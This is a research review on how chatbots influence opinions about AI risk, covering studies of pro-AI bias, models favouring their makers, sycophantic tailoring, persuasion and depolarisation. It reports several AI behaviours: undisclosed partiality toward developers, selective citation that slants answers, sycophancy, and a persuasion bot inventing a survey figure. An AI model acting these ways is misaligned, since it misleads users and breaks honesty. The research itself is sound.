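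Models can also share a bias in favour of AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that when models gave open-ended advice about investments, courses, careers and start-ups, most of their lists included AI, usually in first place. Changing only a job's title, from an ordinary one to a closely matched AI one, raised the salary that models predicted by about 10%. These results don't measure beliefs about danger, but the bias could affect how people think about AI and jobs. The same model might tell a student that AI has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and that she should build her career on it. If most models give that career advice, it could shift what the whole public expects.

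### How chatbots treat their makers

Much of the news about AI risk concerns the conduct of particular companies. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models treat the companies that made them more favourably than others. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, ranging from OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data to a customer's month-long wait for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. They used 25 prompt templates to question 21 models, three from each company, about the stories. The prompts included requests for a summary or an accuracy check, and questions about whether to boycott the company or regulate it more. Other AI models graded each answer from 1 to 5 on its language, content and completeness, with higher grades for answers more favourable to the company.

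The raw grades would be misleading, because some companies' scandals are worse than others' and some models grade every company mildly, so the estimate of partiality adjusts for both. Suppose Company A's models average 3.2 on stories about Company A and 2.8 on stories about its rivals, a difference of 0.4. Other companies' models average 2.7 and 2.6 on the same two sets of stories, which suggests that 0.1 of the difference reflects milder scandals at Company A. The remaining 0.3 is favouritism. Dividing it by 4, the range of the scale, gives a partiality of 0.075.

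The full calculation does this for all the companies at once:

**grade = average + model + story + grader + template + partiality × (½ or −½)**

The last term is ½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it is not. A partiality of 0 would mean no favouritism, and 1 would mean the model was always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible to everyone else.

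| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The results for the first four companies are very unlikely to be due to chance, while those for Alibaba, Meta and Google are compatible with no favouritism. xAI's figure corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale, and OpenAI's to about 0.14. A user comparing two answers would probably not notice an effect as small as OpenAI's, which Finke and Casper needed thousands of answers to detect.

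Finke and Casper report that the newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies with a significant effect, but their figures are weak evidence of a trend. OpenAI's newest model scored 0.031 and its oldest 0.032, while two of xAI's three models tied at 0.130. DeepSeek's partiality rose from 0.065 to 0.133 before falling to 0.048. Newer models may also be better at detecting when they are being tested.

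Favouritism can take the form of doubt about the source. A keyword search of the answers found that Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic, compared with 9% of answers about other companies. But two of these models sometimes disclosed that Anthropic had made them, and one answer advised the user to treat its analysis with scepticism for that reason. No other company's models did this. The experiment cannot show whether companies trained their models to be partial, produced the effect by accident, or had no direct part in it.

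### Forecasts that change with the company's name

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for a similar bias in forecasts. In one test, a user mentions that they may invest in a named AI company and asks how likely the "AI bubble" is to burst within five years. The researchers varied the company and averaged the forecasts over thousands of answers. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude gave probabilities 2.3, 3.2 and 6.5 percentage points lower when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in another company. The two OpenAI GPT models tested showed no such difference. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2 points higher when the investment was in Google.

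A partly innocent explanation is that a model might take the question to be about how the named company would fare. That is harder to defend in the second test, where the user quotes a post sceptical of current AI and mentions a company only as a tag at the end. The user then asks whether any company will use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 3.2 points higher when the tag was Anthropic. Gemini's was 3.9 points lower when the tag was Google, though most of that difference came from one of the three wordings.

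*Corporate Loyalty* and *Value Leakage* both found that Claude models favoured Anthropic and that Google's models did not favour Google. The papers differ on OpenAI, whose models were slightly partial about news stories but neutral in these forecasts. Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank models. They developed most of the tests on Claude first, which probably makes Claude look worse.

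It is also unclear whether a chatbot that favours a company makes people more or less worried about AI. A gentle account of a scandal makes the company look safer. A higher estimate of the chance of artificial general intelligence makes the company's technology look more promising, but it may frighten someone who expects humans to lose control of such systems.

Users would have trouble correcting for the bias, because the models rarely disclosed it. Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest when answering the investment question but seldom said the conflict had affected its estimate. In the second test, it usually didn't mention a conflict.

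A model can also slant an answer by choosing what to include. In another test, a user weighing a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. The paper is real, and Claude mostly cited it as a reason to accept the less interesting job. A chatbot could slant an account of AI risk in the same way without writing anything false.

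### Whether answers depend on the user

Researchers who want to test whether a chatbot tailors its answers have to give it some idea of who is asking. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play five political characters, from the far left to the populist right. Each character could be confrontational, curious or sympathetic, and the researchers ran each of the 15 combinations 100 times. The characters argued with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, expressing opinions but never naming their ideology. Each tried to persuade the chatbot and ended the conversation with one code word if it thought it had succeeded and another if it had given up.

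According to the abstract, the chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. This is weaker evidence of different political realities than it sounds, because the characters were not taking opposite sides of the same propositions. On vaccines, the populist character argued that drug companies are financially compromised, while the mainstream liberal argued that vaccine conspiracy theories threaten public health. A chatbot could agree with both without contradicting itself. The character also judged for itself whether it had persuaded the chatbot.

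The questions Bisbee and colleagues asked after each conversation are a better test, because the wording was the same for everyone. When they asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 US presidential election, ChatGPT clearly answered no in about 60–70% of cases after talking to the most conservative character, compared with over 85% after talking to centrists and liberals. In the remaining cases, it typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigators had found no evidence. ChatGPT's answers about the main cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good hardly varied with the user's politics. When the researchers asked instead for confidence scores from 0 to 100, the chatbots gave different scores to different characters for the same factual claims.

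Both chatbots also matched the news sources they recommended to the user's politics, though Grok recommended conservative outlets such as Fox News to a wider range of characters than ChatGPT did. This tailoring could affect what people read after the conversation, even if the chatbot's own answers were balanced.

Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as upper limits, because the characters expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also scored the user's and ChatGPT's wording in 7,674 real political conversations, from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher. ChatGPT therefore echoed people's vocabulary to some extent, but an answer can use a person's words and still reject their claims.

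The versions of ChatGPT in that study are now old: GPT-4o in the experiment, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the real conversations. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six newer systems in 7,500 conversations. Scripted users revealed a view in small talk, asked a question about the topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, four of the systems behaved quite differently:

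| System | Behaviour on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Took a position with most users and leaned towards each user's side |
| Grok 4.3 | Leaned towards conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without leaning towards them, and with almost nobody else |
| Gemma 4 | Declined to take a position with anyone |

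On climate change, five of the six systems gave every user the answer that scientists broadly accept, while Grok made the largest concessions to sceptics. All six agreed with each user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Timoneda concludes that every system can tailor its answers and that developers limit this where agreeing with users would be damaging.

However, how readily a model agrees with users can also depend on their politics. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) found in almost 150,000 simulated conversations that models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. Further training on different political texts could largely remove or reverse the difference. An earlier study that Timoneda cites found that models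 accommodated conservatives more when the prompt stated the user's identity, so it is not settled which side models favour. If models also favoured left-leaning users in conversations about AI, a liberal who feared losing her job to AI might get more agreement than a conservative with the same fear.

### What would carry over to AI risk

None of these studies tested whether a chatbot's answers about AI risk change with what it knows about the user. Results on other subjects are mixed. The probability of extinction is less settled than the cause of global warming, so a chatbot has more room to agree with the user. But nearly all the models in Kauk's study gave similar figures, so they may have a default answer that is hard to shift.

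Researchers could test this directly by asking the main consumer chatbots Kauk's question after conversations with worried, dismissive and neutral users. They should vary users' political party separately from their worry about AI, because chatbots, like feeds, could push worried and unworried people apart within each party and leave the partisan gap almost unchanged. They should also record which risks and news sources the chatbot mentions, since two users could get the same 10% figure with different reasons for it.

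Of the three patterns, tailoring could polarise views most directly, because it gives people who already disagree different accounts that fit their existing beliefs. Uniform answers might instead move the whole public towards the same figure and the same favourite cause.

Answers that favour a chatbot's maker would widen the partisan gap only if supporters of the two parties used different chatbots. Even then, they would mainly affect opinions about particular companies. Grok may describe xAI's conduct more favourably than Gemini does, but the evidence so far does not show that the two differ on whether AI could escape human control.

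## Whether talking to a chatbot moves people apart or together

A chatbot that leans towards each user's opinion may or may not drive people apart, depending on how far it leans and how people respond to its answers.

### Two users and a formula

Suppose a user estimates some risk at x. The chatbot has a default estimate, c, which it would give to somebody it knew nothing about, and it adjusts that figure to the user's view:

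**answer = c + k(x − c)**

k measures how much the chatbot tailors its estimate to the user. At k = 0 everyone gets the default estimate, and at k = 1 each user gets their own estimate back. Above 1, the chatbot gives an estimate further from the default than the user's own, so someone more worried than the default hears that things are even worse than she thought.

The user then moves a fraction w of the way from x towards the answer. The new estimate is (1 − w + wk)x + w(1 − k)c. The part containing c is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when you subtract one user's estimate from another's:

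**new gap = (1 − w + wk) × old gap**

If people move at all, the gap narrows when k is below 1, stays the same when k is 1, and widens when k is above 1.

Suppose Ines thinks there is no chance of AI causing human extinction, and Tom puts the chance at 70%. In this example, the default is 10%, the typical figure in Kauk's survey of models, and both users move a fifth of the way towards the answer (w = 0.2).

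| Tailoring (k) | Answer to Ines | Answer to Tom | Ines afterwards | Tom afterwards | Gap in points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 58% | 56 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 40% | 1% | 64% | 63 | 32.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 70% | 0% | 70% | 70 | 35% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 76% | 76 | 38% |

In the last row the formula would give Ines an answer of −5%. A probability can't go below zero, so the gap grows to 76 points instead of 77.

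At k = 0.5, the chatbot gives Tom a risk estimate eight times as high as the one it gives Ines, yet their views still end up closer together. Evidence that chatbots tailor their answers, such as the abortion tests in the previous section, therefore does not show that they polarise people. To polarise people, a chatbot has to push them beyond the views they started with.

The default affects where people end up but not how far apart they are. If c were 90% and k were 0, Ines would move to 18% and Tom to 74%. The gap would again be 56 points, but their average would rise to 46%. So in principle, an alarming chatbot can narrow the gap as much as a calming one.

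The formula assumes that everyone gives the chatbot the same weight, which may be wrong. If some people trust it more than others, it can move them apart even without tailoring its answers. Suppose someone at 30% moves a fifth of the way towards the 10% default, to 26%, while Tom dismisses the same answer and stays at 70%. The gap between them grows from 40 points to 44.

### When people only grow more certain

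At k = 1, the chatbot repeats Ines's estimate to her and Tom's to him. Neither changes their estimate, but both may mistake the repetition for independent support and become more confident.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out how a sycophantic chatbot would affect a perfectly rational user. The user shares a hunch, the chatbot offers examples that would be typical if the hunch were true, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Each user becomes increasingly confident in their original hunch, without any bias or wishful thinking, even though the average belief across many such users does not change.

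This can polarise people who start with the same belief, as an invented example shows. Everyone in a group thinks it equally likely that AI will or won't destroy more jobs than it creates. If it will, 80% of studies will find job losses, and if it won't, 20% will. Half the group guess that it will and half that it won't, and the chatbot shows each person one study, chosen as if their guess were right. A study that finds losses raises a person's belief that AI will destroy more jobs to 80%, and one that doesn't lowers it to 20%. People who guessed "losses" end up at 68% on average (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), and the others at 32%. The group's average is still 50%, but the two halves are now 36 points apart. A fair sample of studies would have moved both halves in the same direction, towards the right answer.

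So on a yes/no question, growing more certain is a way of moving apart, although on a question of degree it need not be.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it. Over the next rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied more sequences. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but a participant could easily guess a narrower one, such as "goes up by two". The sequence 8-10-12 seems to confirm that guess, while 2-8-14 rules it out.

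| What the chatbot did | Found the rule | Change in confidence, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Followed an instruction to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Followed an instruction to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no instructions on which sequences to show | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The last row is the worrying one, because the chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. Another version praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of its users found the rule. Flattery alone was apparently no worse than the chatbot's ordinary choice of examples.

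The number puzzle result may not carry over to conversations about AI risk, because people have no prior convictions about the puzzle. Batista and Griffiths say it remains to be seen whether the same thing happens with political beliefs. A request for another example also invites a confirming one, whereas "how dangerous is AI?" may not.

### Chatbots with instructions to agree

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that chatbots move people apart. It reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One version of the chatbot had instructions to affirm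 the person's view of gun control, another had instructions to question it, a third had no instructions, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. The questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. According to the study's abstract, it also lowered certainty, but Iyer gives no figure for this. If supporters and opponents of gun control each moved 2.68 points further from the middle, the gap between them would grow by about 5.4 points. A chatbot instructed to agree can therefore behave as if k were above 1.

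GPT-4o without instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, which surprised the researchers. The division in this study came from a chatbot instructed to take the user's side.

That could still matter outside the laboratory if people seek such chatbots out. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot to the one that challenged them. They also saw the agreeable one as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. In the formula's terms, people may give more weight (w) to the answers that most entrench their views.

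The third experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to test the effects of flattery and evidence separately. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeable ones did, but only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation made the conversation more enjoyable, while one-sided facts changed people's attitudes. This fits the number puzzle, where the harm came from the choice of examples. A translator who fears for her job may enjoy hearing that her worry is understandable, but seeing four studies of job losses and none of job gains would do more to make her view more extreme.

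A second large experiment, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, had GPT-4 talk to 1,968 people about issues such as housing and immigration, with instructions either to strengthen or to weaken their views. Conversations meant to weaken people's views lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, while those meant to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This may be partly because people who already feel sure have little room to feel surer. The newer models that Rathje and colleagues used may also have been better at supplying supportive facts. Both studies found that a chatbot can make people less certain, but only Rathje and colleagues found that it can make them more certain.

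Sycophancy may also affect how people treat each other. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal disputes, such as quarrels between friends. Iyer reports that the 11 models they examined endorsed users' actions 50% more than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they were right and were less willing to repair the relationship. If this effect carried over to politics, it would increase affective polarisation more than it would increase disagreement about AI, but the study did not cover political opponents.

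### Chatbots with instructions to argue back

Other researchers have told chatbots to do the opposite. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,035 Americans in early 2025 about the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit, gun regulation and energy policy. Each person then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini about the issue on which their view was most extreme. Some chatbots argued bluntly against that view. Others argued against it while acknowledging the user's points, and some of these also asked questions. A control group talked about firefighters instead.

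Across the two experiments, people who encountered counterarguments became less extreme than the control group by about 0.27 standard deviations, or roughly 0.3 points on a scale from 0 (the middle) to 5 (either end). The first experiment alone found no significant difference in extremity between the groups, so the result depends on combining the two.

The study also shows why a control group is essential. In the second experiment, participants moved 0.63 of a point towards the middle on average. If the two groups that met counterarguments moved about 0.3 of a point more than the control group, which had only talked about firefighters, the control group must have moved by about 0.4. Hruschka and Appel had picked each person's most extreme answer, and such answers tend to be milder when you ask again. Comparing only before and after would have made the chatbot's effect look more than twice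 as large as it was.

A chatbot's politeness made no difference to how far people's positions moved. But people felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them after talking to a chatbot that listened and acknowledged the other view than after talking to a blunt one.

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, measured the gap between liberals and conservatives directly. In his first experiment, 811 Americans rated their support for helping Ukraine from 1 to 7 and then chatted with GPT-4o for up to six minutes. Walter had instructed the chatbot to bring everyone to the midpoint of 4 and given it separate arguments for liberals and conservatives. The average gap fell from 1.86 points to 1.58 (15%). With k = 0 and the midpoint as the default, that corresponds to a w of 0.15, a little below the value in the example of Ines and Tom. Most people did not change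 their answer, so the drop came from a minority who moved by a point or more.

A follow-up survey about a month later, disguised as an unrelated study, reached 70% of the participants and still found a significant effect. In the comparison group, the chatbot was instructed to make people feel "validated in their opinions" and leave them more confident, yet the gap between liberals and conservatives did not change. This is some evidence that validation alone does not push people apart.

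Walter's second experiment, with 838 people, compared the chatbot's effect on views about immigration with the effects of human persuaders, who could earn a bonus for changing someone's mind, and a plain list of the same arguments. The list produced the largest change, but the three did not differ significantly. Although people enjoyed the chatbot more, the arguments themselves seem to have caused the change. This experiment had no untreated group, and Walter excluded people who started at the midpoint, so some of the movement towards the middle may be the drift that also affected Hruschka and Appel's control group.

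In both studies, someone had to decide which way the chatbot should push. Whoever writes the instructions for a depolarising chatbot about AI risk also chooses where opinion should settle. The midpoint of a seven-point scale is a defensible target for opinion on aid to Ukraine, but for the probability of extinction the midpoint is 50%, and a chatbot that led everyone there would alarm most of the public.

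A conversation with a chatbot that moderates someone's view on one issue may not change their views on others. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own position against an AI partner moved towards the partner's side on the issue they discussed, but their views on three other issues stayed the same. Talking someone out of an extreme view about AI and jobs might therefore not change their view about extinction from AI.

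A conversation can also change feelings without changing positions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party and either agreed or disagreed with them. The baseline for comparison was a chatbot that supported the user's own party and agreed with them. Relative to that baseline, a chatbot from the other party that agreed with the user reduced affective polarisation by 11%, mostly by making people warmer towards that party. A chatbot from the user's own party that disagreed reduced it by 7%, mostly by making people cooler towards their own party. Neither changed people's positions on the issue, and the changes in feeling had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

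### Chatbots without instructions to persuade

Most people talk to chatbots that nobody has told to validate or depolarise them, so studies of ordinary chatbot behaviour are more relevant here. The largest, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 moral and practical decisions from economics and the social sciences. The advice was measurably sycophantic, using flattering language and offering more considerations in favour of whatever the person was already inclined to do. Nevertheless, people on average moved away from their initial leanings, and their choices became less polarised. Most of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had predicted otherwise.

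This is what the formula gives for a k between 0 and 1. If a sycophantic adviser mentions three reasons for your choice and one against it, the one against may still be new to you. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model more sycophantic, its depolarising effect weakened, as expected when k moves towards 1.

The two studies give mixed evidence on whether the market will favour flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study did not prefer more sycophantic advice, whereas those in Rathje and colleagues' study liked the agreeable chatbot best. But Rathje and colleagues compared an eagerly supportive chatbot with one designed to challenge people, while Conlon and Schwardmann varied the degree of sycophancy in advice that was already helpful. People may dislike being contradicted without wanting more flattery than they get now.

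Choices may also be easier to change than opinions. People deciding how to invest want to get it right, whereas their views on gun control may partly express what sort of person they are. But the depolarising effect appeared in moral and subjective tasks as well as in tasks with right answers, which suggests that it isn't limited to practical matters. AI risk involves choices, such as whether to retrain for another career, as well as questions on which most people have opinions, such as whether AI could wipe out humanity.

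In the Financial Times analysis *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch used survey data on policy preferences to test how the main chatbots shape political conversations. He reports that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions, with Grok nudging towards the centre-right and ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek towards the centre-left. He finds the same when the chatbots know the user's politics.

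In a critique for UnHerd (2026), the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch points out that the users were language models playing people. By his account, Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80% of their initial opinion plus 20% of the chatbot's. Burn-Murdoch took the 20% from experiments in which chatbots were told to persuade, and Rosen-Birch argues that those experiments don't support applying that figure to everyone.

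The criticism is sound. The 80/20 weighting assumes that w is 0.2, and under that assumption any chatbot whose answers are less extreme than its users' views must, by arithmetic, bring those users closer together. The analysis therefore doesn't test whether real people are persuaded. It does show that the chatbots' answers were on average more moderate than the views of hardline users (k was below 1).

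Rosen-Birch is less convincing when he objects that Burn-Murdoch ignores sycophancy. Burn-Murdoch's analysis tested chatbots that knew the user's politics, and Conlon and Schwardmann found with real people that a sycophantic chatbot can still moderate users' views.

Chatbots could tailor their answers more as people use them more. Penn State researchers found that long conversations and stored details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to mirror that person's views (*AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*). Almost all the experiments above involved a single short conversation with a chatbot that had no memory of the participant, so they may understate k for regular users. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice moderated frequent users more than occasional ones. Frequent use differs from one long conversation, though, and nobody seems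 to have followed the same people and their chatbots for months.

### Chatbots that campaign

A chatbot could also favour one side. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that promoted one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election or the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The table shows how much more likely people were to say they would vote for a candidate if their chatbot had promoted that candidate rather than the rival.

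| Election | Candidate | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
| Canada | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

In the United States, the effects on voting intentions did not differ significantly between Harris and Trump supporters, so a single campaigning chatbot moved both groups in the same direction.

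The effect is different if people choose a chatbot from their own side. The pro-Trump model raised Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and the pro-Harris model raised Harris supporters' by 2.4. Similarly, a worried person who talks to a chatbot that warns about AI, or an enthusiast who talks to one that promotes it, might become more willing to act on their existing view.

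Facts made the model more persuasive here too. In Canada, support for Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after people talked to a model that could use facts in his favour, but by only 2.5 points when the model was told to avoid them.

Chatbots are not necessarily more persuasive than older methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared how persuasive a chatbot and 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements were on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. It found no consistent difference among 5,267 people. A chatbot's possible advantage is that it can keep talking to people who would skip an advertisement.

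It is unclear how long these effects last. The effect on people's positions in Walter's study lasted for a month and the loss of confidence in the GPT-4 experiment for up to three weeks, while the warmer feelings in Kim's study faded. A chatbot conversation leaves nothing behind like the accounts that X's algorithm led people to follow, so unless people return to the chatbot, its influence depends on what they remember.

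### Conversations about AI risk itself

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a nonprofit, built a chatbot specifically to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction. The fund campaigns on that danger and recruits the chatbot's users partly through advertisements. It says that users, on average, moved nearly halfway towards completely changing their minds.

The figure comes from 24 ratings. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025), written by the chatbot's builder, reports an average of 4.46 out of 10 and a median of 5. After a message, users answered "How helpful was this?" on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". Because the question is about helpfulness and the top of the scale is about persuasion, a 5 could come from someone who found the answer fairly useful but changed no opinion. One person who gave a 0 commented that they were already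 convinced, and some positive ratings came from AI safety researchers, who presumably had no doubts to overcome.

The ratings show little more than that some visitors liked the answers, because nobody recorded what users believed beforehand and there was no comparison group. Samin's main concern is that people who leave a rating may differ from those who don't. Taken literally, a 45% move towards the chatbot's position would be three times the narrowing that Walter measured in a randomised experiment.

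The chatbot has also supplied false evidence. A commenter on Samin's post found that it had cited a 69% survey figure and a quotation, neither of which was in the paper it named. Samin accepted that it had invented the number, but replied that most conversations are about arguments, not surveys, and that elsewhere the chatbot clearly said that most machine learning researchers don't expect doom. Inventing facts is a serious fault in a chatbot of this kind, because much of the persuasion in the experiments above came from facts.

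Even a very persuasive version would not obviously polarise the public. It argues for the same conclusion with everyone, so k is close to 0 and c is high. If people of all views used it, they would become more worried and more alike, but if only already worried people clicked on the advertisements, it would move them further from everyone else.

Persuasion by humans can shift views on the same subject considerably, at least in a receptive audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people at a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, and those least familiar with the subject moved most. Attendees had chosen to come, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. The result suggests that views on this subject are easy to move, but a before-and-after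 survey of such an audience is weak evidence about the wider public.

Two early experiments randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot and then asked about their attitudes to AI. For *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (2025), Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues recruited 220 participants in April 2023 and had some of them talk briefly with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The conversation made them less afraid of the chatbot itself and of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not of AI in more abstract or speculative areas. It also had no effect on their hopes for AI's benefits to society. Using a chatbot may therefore calm people about everyday AI without changing their views of remote dangers.

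In June 2023, Guingrich and Graziano recruited 402 Americans for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. Hedrih (2026) explains in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that one group chatted with ChatGPT, Replika or Anima for at least ten minutes before answering questions such as whether they worried that AI would take over the world. The other group answered the questions without chatting first. Most people disagreed with the gloomiest statements. The main findings concern personality, loneliness and familiarity with technology rather than the effect of the conversation. With about 200 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only an effect of around 0.28 standard deviations or more. Hruschka and Appel found an effect of about that size with chatbots instructed to argue.

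Both experiments tested the effect of contact with a chatbot rather than of its answers about danger, and both took place when chatbots were a novelty. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to discuss AI risk with an ordinary chatbot and then measured whether their views moved apart. Researchers could use such an experiment to estimate both halves of the formula. They would record each person's estimate of a specific risk, then the chatbot's estimate, then the person's estimate immediately afterwards and a month later. They could estimate k by comparing the chatbot's answers with users' starting views. To estimate w, they would compare changes in users' views with those answers, and with changes in a group that discussed something else.

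## How people choose and interpret evidence about AI risk

Feeds and chatbots present material, but people decide what to open, which parts to focus on and what to believe. Suppose three people see a headline about an AI model that broke out of its test environment. Ann scrolls past because she thinks talk of AI danger is silly, which is selective exposure. Ben opens the article but focuses on the paragraph about engineers containing the model within an hour, which is selective attention. Carla reads the whole article and concludes that the company staged the incident for publicity. This is motivated reasoning if she believes it because she would rather not worry about AI. The same conclusion would not be motivated reasoning if she reached it because she has grounds to distrust the company.

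A more varied feed might help Ann, but not Ben or Carla, who already have the whole article. Almost all the evidence on what people choose and notice comes from research on other topics, but a few studies of how people interpret evidence deal with AI risk.

### Choosing what to read

*Feeling validated versus being correct* (Hart et al., 2009) pooled studies in which people chose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them. People preferred supportive information by 0.36 standard deviations, a moderate effect. According to *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, this equals choosing 1.92 supportive items for every opposing one, across 91 studies. About a third of the items people chose therefore opposed their views, far more than in an echo chamber.

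The preference for information that agrees with one's beliefs was stronger among people firmly committed to those beliefs. Fewer people are probably that committed to their views on AI risk than to their views on party politics, so selective exposure may be weaker for AI risk. It could be stronger for people who have built a career on AI or campaigned against it.

People also get one-sided information without choosing it. *Attitudes in a Polarized World* (2023) distinguishes exposure people choose from de facto exposure, which comes from living among like-minded people. An illustrator may hear mostly dread about AI and a programmer mostly enthusiasm because of who their colleagues are. A ranked feed can have the same effect.

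### How the wording of a question steers the answer

People who use a search engine or chatbot partly choose their evidence through the words they type. "Jobs AI will destroy" and "jobs AI will create" bring up different pages, even if the software has no information about the user.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, none about AI risk, of how 9,906 people searched for information and updated their beliefs. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on subjects such as nuclear energy and crime, then wrote a search query to learn more. Depending on the subject, 9% to 34% of the queries were slanted in one direction. The slant matched people's beliefs only weakly, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 in another study, where people asked about the health effects of a food or drink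 of their choice. Only 8% of the people in that study said they had worded the query to confirm what they already believed, so most of the slant was probably unintentional.

A slanted query can have a large effect on opinion. When Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to search Google for "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad", the two groups' opinions then differed by 1.39 standard deviations. This was the largest of six such differences, and the smallest was 0.29, for crime rates. When people read answers from ChatGPT instead, the difference was about 0.5 for nuclear energy, crime rates and petrol prices, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. These figures compare opposite slants, and most people's own queries had no slant, so the effect in everyday use must be smaller.

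Leung and Urminsky ran an experiment closer to everyday use. They asked 751 people about the health effects of caffeine before and after a Google search, and randomly assigned them to use either their own query or "caffeine health benefits and risks". Views moved closer together in both groups. For every point that separated two people beforehand, an average of 0.64 of a point remained after they searched in their own words, and 0.55 after the neutral query. Some of that narrowing is probably the drift towards milder answers that also affected Hruschka and Appel's control group. But because assignment was random, the difference between the groups suggests that people's own wording preserved some of the gap that a neutral query would have closed.

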